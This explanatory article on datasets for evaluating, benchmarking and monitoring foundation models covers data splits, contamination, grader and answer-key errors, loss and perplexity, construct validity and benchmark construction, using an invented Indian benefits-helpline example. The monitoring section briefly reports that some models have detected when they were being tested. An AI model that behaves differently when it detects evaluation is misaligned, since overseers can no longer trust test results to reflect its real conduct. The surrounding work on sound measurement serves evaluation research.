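# Datasets for evaluating, benchmarking and monitoring foundation models

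## What evaluation data are and how they differ from training data

A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known examples. Evaluation data are the texts, questions and records that people use to test how well such a model works. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model, buyers to compare products, and public bodies to judge risks. All three groups rely on scores whose meaning depends on how the data were made.

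### Pretraining and later training

Developers train a foundation model in stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Later stages use smaller, more carefully selected datasets, such as solved problems and example conversations. The training corpus is everything the model learns from across these stages.

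The Allen Institute for AI has published the proportions for its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. They continued with 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then with another 50 or 100 billion that included long documents. Finally, they taught the models to respond to users, with example responses, comparisons between better and worse responses, and rewards for good answers.

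### Training, validation and test data

A model's performance on its training data is a poor guide to its performance on other data. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrate this by comparing a model that predicts the same number b for every case with one that predicts wx + b, a straight line in the input x. The line never does worse on the training data, because setting w to zero gives the constant model, and some other value of w will almost always fit slightly better. According to the notes, this is true even if the data are random noise.

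What a user cares about is the generalization error: the expected loss on a random future example, where loss is a penalty for a wrong or unlikely prediction. An evaluator estimates it by averaging over n examples from outside the training data:

estimated error = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

Poor results on the training data reveal that a model has learned too little. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that results on the training data do not reveal overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in that data.

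Practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. Training data determine the model's parameters. Validation data guide choices such as the model's architecture and when to stop training, and test data stay unused until those choices are final. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, classifies data by how they are used, so data consulted to decide when to stop training are development data, whatever they are called. The guide also recommends reporting absolute counts beside percentages. A model that gets 17 of 18 test cases right scores 94.4%, but if only one of those cases is positive, the result is hardly any evidence that the model can detect positives.

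Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a form of "training on the testing data". Once developers use earlier test scores to design new models, those models are no longer independent of the test data and the statistical guarantee no longer holds. For image classifiers, the harm was smaller than the theory suggested. Researchers reused the same public test sets for years, but according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, model rankings still carried over to other datasets, although accuracy figures did not.

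Expecting the same of foundation models would be risky because they train on web crawls that differ from one developer to the next, and an evaluator usually cannot know what a given model has seen. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its corpus contained more practice material, or even the test items themselves, a problem known as contamination. Some developers set whole benchmarks aside as a partial safeguard. Ettinger and colleagues used a large suite of tests to guide the development of Olmo 3 but reserved four benchmarks and did not run the model on them before its release.

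Outside evaluators also need to split their data, because they reword prompts and change settings until a model performs properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but the three sets must not share any items.

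### The parts of a benchmark

A test item is one question or task together with the means of scoring the response. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. (The network calls such a set an "evaluation"; usage varies.)

A typical item in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, describes three identical balls touching on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball resting on top. The model must find the tension T in the rope, given that each ball weighs P. The prompt is the full text that the model receives, which includes this question and any instructions about format. The answer key is T = (√6/18)P. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, compares the response with the key. A metric then combines the grades for all items into one figure. One such metric, "mean@4", is the average accuracy over four attempts at each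 question. Another, "pass@4", is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

Any of these parts can fail. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review items from six physics benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had answered the rope question with P/(3√6), which matches the key once top and bottom are multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader, a program that compares the written form of two expressions, gave it zero. After the team replaced the grader and removed defective questions, the model's mean@4 on its PHYBench sample rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, and it moved from last to first among three models.

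The new ranking of the models is less reliable than the rise in their scores. On PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong, so every defective question they removed was one that this model had failed, which favors it in the ranking. But the other two models also gained more than 40 points each, which this selection cannot easily explain. Across PHYBench and two similar benchmarks, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the question, and the other four to the model.

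Tasks with many acceptable answers need a rubric, which lists scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A second language model often applies the rubric, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking that model's scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Why test data need properties that training data can lack

Pretraining text needs no answer key, because the next word is the target. A test item, unlike pretraining text, has to measure something. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) identifies it as one of 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers going back to 1981.

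Training also tolerates repetition. Ettinger and colleagues first cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, then deliberately repeated good material. For example, they repeated 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to supply 152 billion tokens of the final mix. In a test set, a duplicated item counts twice in the average but adds no information about the model.

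Errors matter most. Ambiguous examples may be usable in training, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observe, because the noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark each label counts as the truth. Suppose that a share e of the answer keys is wrong. A model's reported score is then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where a is its accuracy on the sound items and m is the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. The gap between two models is

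gap = (1 − e) × (a₁ − a₂) + e × (m₁ − m₂)

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the items with correct keys still preserve nearly all of the gap in accuracy between two models, but the items with wrong keys can add or subtract up to five points. So two equally able models will appear two points apart if one matches the wrong keys 40 percentage points more often than the other.

Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks by finding items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. One reward model (a model that scores responses, often to train other models) agreed with the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or excessive tuning towards the benchmark could explain this, but the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

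If wrong answer keys affect all models' scores about equally, the ranking survives. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which introduces a coding benchmark, supports this view with evidence from an older benchmark, HumanEval, where stricter tests cut reported scores by up to 19–29% but barely changed the order of models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten popular test sets. Correcting them left the rankings examined unchanged, though a modest increase in the share of errors would have reversed some of them. Larger models were more likely to reproduce the systematic mistakes of the people or programs that labelled the data. *BigO(Bench)* responds that a model must first have learned those mistakes in training, which its own models had no chance to do. Nobody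 outside the developer can rule out that a foundation model with an undisclosed training corpus has learned them.

The 5% figure is realistic. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). One problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". Error rates can be higher on harder material. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical answer keys for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote. Badly written questions can also change how models rank. When *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on multiple-choice benchmarks with and without such questions, ranks shifted by up to two places, more than chance would produce. A two-point lead on an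 unaudited benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Where evaluation data come from

Evaluators draw on four sources of data. Held-out data takes the least work to prepare because no one has to write questions. It is text of the same kind as the training corpus that developers keep out of training, and they measure how well the model predicts it.

Evaluation tasks can also come from existing records. Examination papers supply questions with answers, and *How2Everything* (2026) turns how-to instructions from the web into a benchmark. Such material is plentiful and often close to real work, but if it is public, it may already be in the training corpus.

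Purpose-written items avoid that problem at first, but they cost more. Questions written by experts can still be flawed. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 original questions on condensed matter theory, Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 and discarded one. The three models' scores then rose by 26 to 32 points. Their order stayed the same, but GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.

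Usage logs record what people ask in practice. For a deployed model, they consist of production traffic, which is real users' requests and the model's responses. They have no answer keys and often contain private information.

The same records can serve both training and evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, as test text for Olmo 3. They also used it to train the filter that rated the quality of web pages for the training corpus. Anyone judging a result therefore needs to know how else the developers used the data.

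### When developers and evaluators use them

During training, developers test intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, to see whether a change in data or method helps. *How2Everything* tracks a seven-billion-parameter model whose score rose from 0.09 early in pretraining to 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after the next stage. These tests must be sensitive to small improvements. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models kept switching between the two answers from one checkpoint to the next.

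Before release, evaluators move from comparing versions to judging whether the finished system is good and safe enough. For this they need test items that were not used in development, and conditions close to real use.

Testing continues after release because a laboratory test cannot reproduce everything that users do. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that models can respond differently to the same input and that some have detected when they were being tested. They define monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation. Monitoring relies mainly on records of the system's use.

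### A running example: the benefits helpline

Later sections also use the following invented example. A state welfare department in India runs a text helpline on public benefits such as pensions, food rations and housing support. It plans to introduce an assistant that answers in Hindi and English, which a contractor will build by adapting an existing foundation model. The helpline handles 50,000 conversations a month, of which 55% are in Hindi in its own script, 20% in Hindi typed in Latin letters and 25% in English. The target population is the full range of uses that a test result is meant to apply to. Here, it is all of the helpline's conversations, including the confused and incomplete ones.

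The department worries most about telling people who qualify for a benefit that they do not, since they may then never apply. One test item describes a 58-year-old widow whose household earns 9,000 rupees a month and who asks in Hindi whether she can get a pension. Under the department's rules (also invented), widows over 40 qualify if their household earns less than 10,000 rupees a month. The reference answer is "yes", with a list of the documents she must bring, and the rubric gives partial credit for a correct answer that omits the documents.

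| Source | Helpline material | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out text | Hindi and English benefit guides kept out of training | The text itself |
| Existing records | Old case files, rewritten as questions | The official's decision, which may have been wrong |
| Purpose-written items | Questions by benefits officers in both languages | A key that a second officer has checked |
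| Logs of use | Conversations with the assistant | A reviewer who reads the conversation afterwards |

While adapting the model, the contractor compares versions on questions made from old case files. The department withholds 600 purpose-written items from the contractor and runs them once, on the version the contractor proposes to release. After the launch, department staff review a sample of conversations every week.

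## Scoring a model on text held back from training

Given the start of a text, a pretrained language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model on held-out text, an evaluator feeds it the text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of T tokens,

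loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example: after the first three words, the evaluator looks up the probability of "chocolate". "Cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the same quantity.

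Loss calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, here 2² = 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers more often use natural logarithms, which give a loss of 1.39 for the same text. The perplexity is then e^1.39, which is also 4. Lower loss and perplexity are better. Confident mistakes raise the average loss a lot. For example, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits.

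Loss and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the text above is 12 bytes long (an English letter takes one byte), and a second model's tokenizer cuts it into six tokens instead of three.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Probabilities | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1/2 each |
| Total cost | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Loss per token | 2 bits | 1 bit |
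| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, so they predicted it equally well. Model B has half the perplexity only because its tokenizer spreads the same total loss over twice as many tokens. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model.

Bits per byte is a fair way to compare two models on the same text, but not to compare a model's performance across languages. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, each character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes. A Hindi sentence in Devanagari therefore tends to get fewer bits per byte than the same sentence in Latin letters, even if both are equally hard for the model to predict.

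### Building a set of held-out texts

The evaluator first chooses domains, which are kinds of text such as news or Python code. A model that predicts one kind of text well may predict another badly, so Paloma, a 2023 benchmark, covered 546 domains.

A developer holds text back before training by setting aside whole documents, since two halves of the same document share names and phrases. Outside evaluators cannot choose what a developer leaves out, so *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects newly published text, which models are less likely to have seen. Its July 2026 dataset has 500 samples in each of 14 categories of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code.

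The next step is to remove near-duplicates, since a news agency's story can appear on dozens of websites and programmers copy files from one project to another. Checking for copies in the training corpus requires access to it. To find copies within the test set, Tan and colleagues use MinHash, which gives each document a short fingerprint so that similar documents tend to have similar fingerprints. They also discard samples that are very short or contain garbled characters, and balance the languages in the non-English encyclopedia category.

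All models must then read the same text. Tan and colleagues cut each sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers. The length matters because models predict better with more preceding text. On longer scientific papers, the encoded size under Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, as a percentage of the original, was 1.7 points lower for text 16–32 kilobytes into a document than for text 1–2 kilobytes in. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model, did slightly better than Qwen on the earlier text but 0.37 points worse on the later text, so a test on short excerpts would have ranked it above Qwen.

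Finally, the evaluator adds up the bits and bytes within each domain and reports a separate figure for each. An overall figure requires choosing how to weight the domains. Tan and colleagues weight all 14 categories equally, so a category of long documents does not dominate.

For the benefits helpline, the contractor would need three domains: Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters and English. Hindi in Latin letters accounts for 20% of conversations but is unlikely to appear in official guides, so that text would have to come from elsewhere, such as old messages to the helpline. The contractor should compare candidate models within each domain, because a total weighted by bytes would count Devanagari for far more than its share of the conversations.

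### Results on newly published text

Tan and colleagues tested 80 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to respond to users. They report the results as compression rates. A technique called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store a token with a probability of 1/8 in 3 bits, so adding up the bits for all the tokens gives the size of an ideally compressed file. The compression rate is that size as a percentage of the original size. Since the original has 8 bits per byte, half a bit per byte is a compression rate of 6.25%. The calculation leaves out the space needed to store the model.

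Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best overall rate, 6.00%. Its results ranged from 3.16% on C++ code, which is highly regular, to 9.17% on English fiction. Larger models generally did better. For a model with P billion parameters, the fitted curve is

compression rate (%) ≈ 3.2 × P^(−0.29) + 5.33

which gives 8.5% for one billion parameters, 7.1% for eight billion and 6.5% for 32 billion. Size accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models on this fit.

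The remaining variation can matter a great deal to a particular user. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both have an overall rate of 6.79%. Olmo is better in all five categories of scientific papers but much worse on non-English encyclopedia articles, at 9.24% against 7.45%. Someone choosing a base model for Hindi couldn't see this difference from the overall figure, and even the non-English category mixes many languages.

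Tan and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on one kind of text do well on another, after adjusting for each model's overall score. Models that did unusually well on code also tended to do so on scientific papers (a correlation of 0.84), but they tended to do no better or worse than expected on news (−0.02).

New text may still have been in a model's training data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and that a model may have been trained on an earlier copy of the same content. The risk grows as the dataset ages, because developers can train new models on it, so it needs regular replacement. The method also requires the model's probability for every token of a text, so in practice outside evaluators can mostly use it only on models they can run themselves.

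### OpenAI's loss record

Developers can score their unreleased models in the same way, and on private text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published such a record for OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, using text from the company's own codebase. It argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), one of his reasons is that models quickly reach top scores on task-specific benchmarks, while loss has remained the same measure for years.

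The losses, in natural-log units per token, were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki links the most recent model to breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. He expects further important abilities to emerge at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones.

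METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, plotted loss against release date for the 13 released data points and fitted two straight lines (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is high partly because the earlier decline was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, some of the steep fall is delayed progress, and extending the new line into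 2027 would overstate future progress. The loss figures are equally consistent with this explanation and with a lasting acceleration.

The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. The same commentary warns that the figures may not be corrected for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it would normally split text into fewer tokens and raise the loss per token. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

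Anyone who copies this design also risks a leak peculiar to private code, where the test files stay out of training but later versions of the same files go in.

The loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also falls over time. But each company uses its own test data, so figures from different companies cannot simply go on the same chart. The trend within each company means more than the difference between companies.

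### How well loss predicts usefulness

Base models with lower loss tend to score higher on tasks, and the correlation is strong. Tan and colleagues tested their 80 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and compared the results with compression rates on scientific papers and code. The rank correlation was −0.88 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.78), so models that compressed better generally answered more questions correctly. Kaplan likewise calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

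The correlation is less helpful for choosing between two similar models. The 80 models range from under one billion parameters to 36 billion, and larger models tend to do better at both prediction and MMLU. The correlation can be strong across that range even if, among models of the same size, the better predictor often scores lower on MMLU.

Differences in training data make the comparison harder still. A model whose corpus resembles the test text will have a lower loss on it, whether or not it is better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not compare losses on a fixed dataset when they trained small models on combinations of corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They used the average over ten benchmarks instead, and repeated training runs because the benchmark scores were noisier. They concluded that better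 data had made training 12 times more efficient, and that better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

After later training, pretraining loss no longer tracks capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Similarly, OpenAI's models became far more capable from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while their pretraining loss barely changed.

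The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, but two broad indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend. To explain this gap, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even if loss tracks ability well today, it might stop doing so once developers have a reason to keep it high. Pachocki proposes limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that developers could game such a limit. In their example, an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z would give almost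 no probability to tokens containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be high. Pachocki notes that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that close to the minimum, a small drop in loss could correspond to a large jump in ability.

For a particular application, the main difficulty is that loss gives every token equal weight. Take a 50-token sentence in a benefits guide stating that a widow's household must earn less than 10,000 rupees a month, and suppose the income limit is a single token. A model that gives that token a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/64 lowers its loss on the sentence by 5 bits, or 0.1 bits per token. Another model could lower its loss just as much by giving every token a probability 7% higher, without learning the limit. The contractor can use loss to narrow down the choice of base models for Hindi, but someone has to ask the finished assistant the widow's question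 to find out whether it answers correctly.

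## Building a benchmark for a particular task

Public benchmarks rarely show how well a model will perform in a particular application. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Leaderboards* that one configuration change at their software company, EPAM, improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in another, and had no effect in a third. An organization therefore often has to build its own test to measure reliably how well a model performs its task.

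### The procedure

The builder works backwards from the statement that the final score should justify. For the benefits helpline, the steps could look like this:

1. State the claim. The department wants to know whether the assistant tells people correctly if they qualify for a benefit, at least as often as its own officers do.
2. Define the ability. To answer the widow's question, the assistant must understand her message, find the right rule and apply it to her age and income. The definition also lists what the test leaves out, such as appeals against a refusal.
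3. Choose source material. The rule book supplies the correct answers, and old messages show how people actually ask.
4. Write the items. Officers phrase each question as a user might and include every fact that the rule requires. They also write variants in which one fact changes the answer, such as an income of 11,000 rupees instead of 9,000.
5. Write the keys or rubrics before looking at any model's responses, so that a fluent wrong answer cannot influence them. For the widow, "yes" might earn two points and the list of documents one.
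6. Have independent experts check the items. A second officer answers each question without seeing the key, and the two settle any difference from the rule book.
7. Pilot the test on a few models other than the contractor's, and on a trivial program. If the right answer to 60% of the questions is "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets 60% of them right, so 65% would be a poor result.
8. Measure human performance. Officers who did not write the items answer a sample of them, with the rule book at hand and the time they would have on a normal day.
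9. Document the choices, the checks and the known faults.

Grynets and colleagues use a "null agent" to run a check like the one in step 7 before they optimize anything against a metric, because the metric may reward the wrong behavior. Piloting also shows whether the instructions are adequate. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-5 on office work, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Adding a general instruction to inspect the layout eliminated them.

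### Construct validity

A test's construct validity depends on the claim people base on its score, because a test can measure one ability well but be poor evidence of another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K as an example. Its problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning as well as arithmetic, so a wrong answer can have several causes. The researchers consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems, but want a clearer argument from anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

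An evaluator can look for several kinds of evidence that a benchmark measures the intended ability. Experts can judge whether the items cover every important part of the ability (content validity). Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The evaluator can also check how well scores predict later performance (predictive validity).

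To find out how often builders provide such evidence, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability | 78.2% |
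| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Draws at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A definition is less useful when experts disagree about it, as they do about 47.8% of the definitions in these papers. Another common weakness is choosing source material because it is convenient. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these questions will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

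The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer. When a second expert reviewed the same paper, the average agreement coefficient was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Conference papers also leave out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

A benchmark may be valid even if the paper introducing it offers no evidence of validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting, and compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

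Models often ranked differently on different tests of the same safety property. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. The tests may still be good, since "bias" covers several things that may not be correlated. But a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on one bias test will do well on another.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning had the opposite problem. They ranked models in much the same way. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, first from one overall ability and then from separate abilities for each benchmark. For pairs of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For tests of refusal paired with tests of excessive refusal, the improvement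 was 0.062.

Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis only separated tests graded by a language model from all others, a shared concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Two such tests may therefore agree partly because they are scored the same way.

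BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. However, model rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Higher BBQ accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less biased.

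The overlap between knowledge and reasoning is harder to interpret. As with loss and MMLU scores, much of the correlation may come from differences in model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how well benchmark scores reflect the abilities they are meant to measure. Psychologists often use factor models, which explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. Applied to language models, these tend to produce one dominant ability that mostly reflects model size. Scaling laws account for size but ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches by assuming that size influences a model's abilities and that these abilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. On results from a public leaderboard,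 the combined model fit better than the factor model, after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model.

Kearns's method requires results from many models on many benchmarks, so a welfare department could not apply it to a single test. But the department could run its questions on about ten of the models whose scores Desai and colleagues have published. If the models' ranking on these questions resembled their ranking on formatting tests more than their ranking on reading or reasoning tests, the department should simplify the format it asks for. Comparing models of similar size would make the result easier to interpret.

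### Four sources of test items

The source of a benchmark's items largely determines what it costs and which claims it can support. Experts wrote the questions for IndQA, a test of Indian culture and languages (OpenAI, *Introducing IndQA*, 2025). For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, professionals turned their own work into tasks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) draws on requests from inside the Russian technology company T-Tech. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called FLAME, in which AI models write questions from textbooks.

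| | Material | Standard for a good response | Usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndQA | 2,278 questions in 12 languages | Expert's rubric and ideal answer | A model |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | A professional's finished work | Professionals |
| T-Tech | A sample from about 100,000 monthly requests | Checked reference answers, or checklists | A model |
| FLAME | 1,854 multiple-choice questions | The correct option | A program |

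For IndQA, 261 experts, all native-level speakers, wrote questions about their own regions and fields. They covered ten areas, including food, law and literature. OpenAI added Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, because people often switch between the two in conversation. Each question has a rubric with weighted criteria, and the score is the share of available points earned. Other experts reviewed the material, and the writers revised it until it passed.

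OpenAI then kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time failed, which leaves room for progress but may put its own models at a disadvantage. Top models, including GPT-5, scored below 40% at launch, according to Parameter. Because the questions were selected for being hard for models, these scores do not mean that the models would fail most ordinary questions about India. The benchmark also does not show whether a model is better at Hindi than at Tamil, since the questions differ between languages. The helpline department wants to compare languages, so it should ask matched questions in Hindi and English.

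GDPval's tasks resemble paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then selected occupations that are mainly digital and have high total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote requests based on their work and supplied the finished product, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average and went through at least three human reviews.

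For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, professionals in the same occupation compared models' work with the human version without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three people graded each attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each of which took more than an hour.

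Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the benchmark's launch, equalling or beating the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for the older GPT-4o, but wrongly describes these figures as wins only, when they also include ties. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a result of 70.9% in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

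Counting ties in the model's favor means that 50% is not the point of equality. If two workers are equally good and a share t of comparisons end in a tie, each will equal or beat the other in

(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

of them. With 20% ties, that is 60%. GPT-5.5 was well above this, so its work on these tasks was at least competitive with the professionals'. But GDPval gives the model all the context it needs and asks for one finished product. It leaves out conversations with colleagues and work that depends on unwritten knowledge. The 84.9% is therefore not the share of these jobs that the model could do.

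Patwardhan and colleagues expected the method to remain useful as models improved, because a strong model could replace the human as the opponent. Later results use a different scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on a variant, GDPval-AA v2, as Elo ratings, which come from chess: 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 should win about 52% of comparisons with Sol, and Sol about 81% with GPT-5.5. These ratings separate the models well, but on their own they do not show how any of them compares with a professional.

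A company can build a benchmark for its own work from its own requests, as T-Tech did. More than 200 internal applications send requests to its models, and many use templates in which only a name or a passage of text changes, so a random sample would contain many near-duplicates. Tsymboi and colleagues grouped requests by template and chose varied examples from each group, with the number from each template proportional to the square root of its frequency. A template with 10,000 requests therefore gets ten times as many examples as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

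This raised the average distance between requests from 0.653 in a random sample to 0.953, but it also made the sample less representative, although Tsymboi and colleagues say it didn't. The mix of applications in the sample differed from the real mix by 0.281, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.001 for random sampling. The average score on the sample therefore can't be taken as the average over the company's requests unless the evaluator corrects for this difference.

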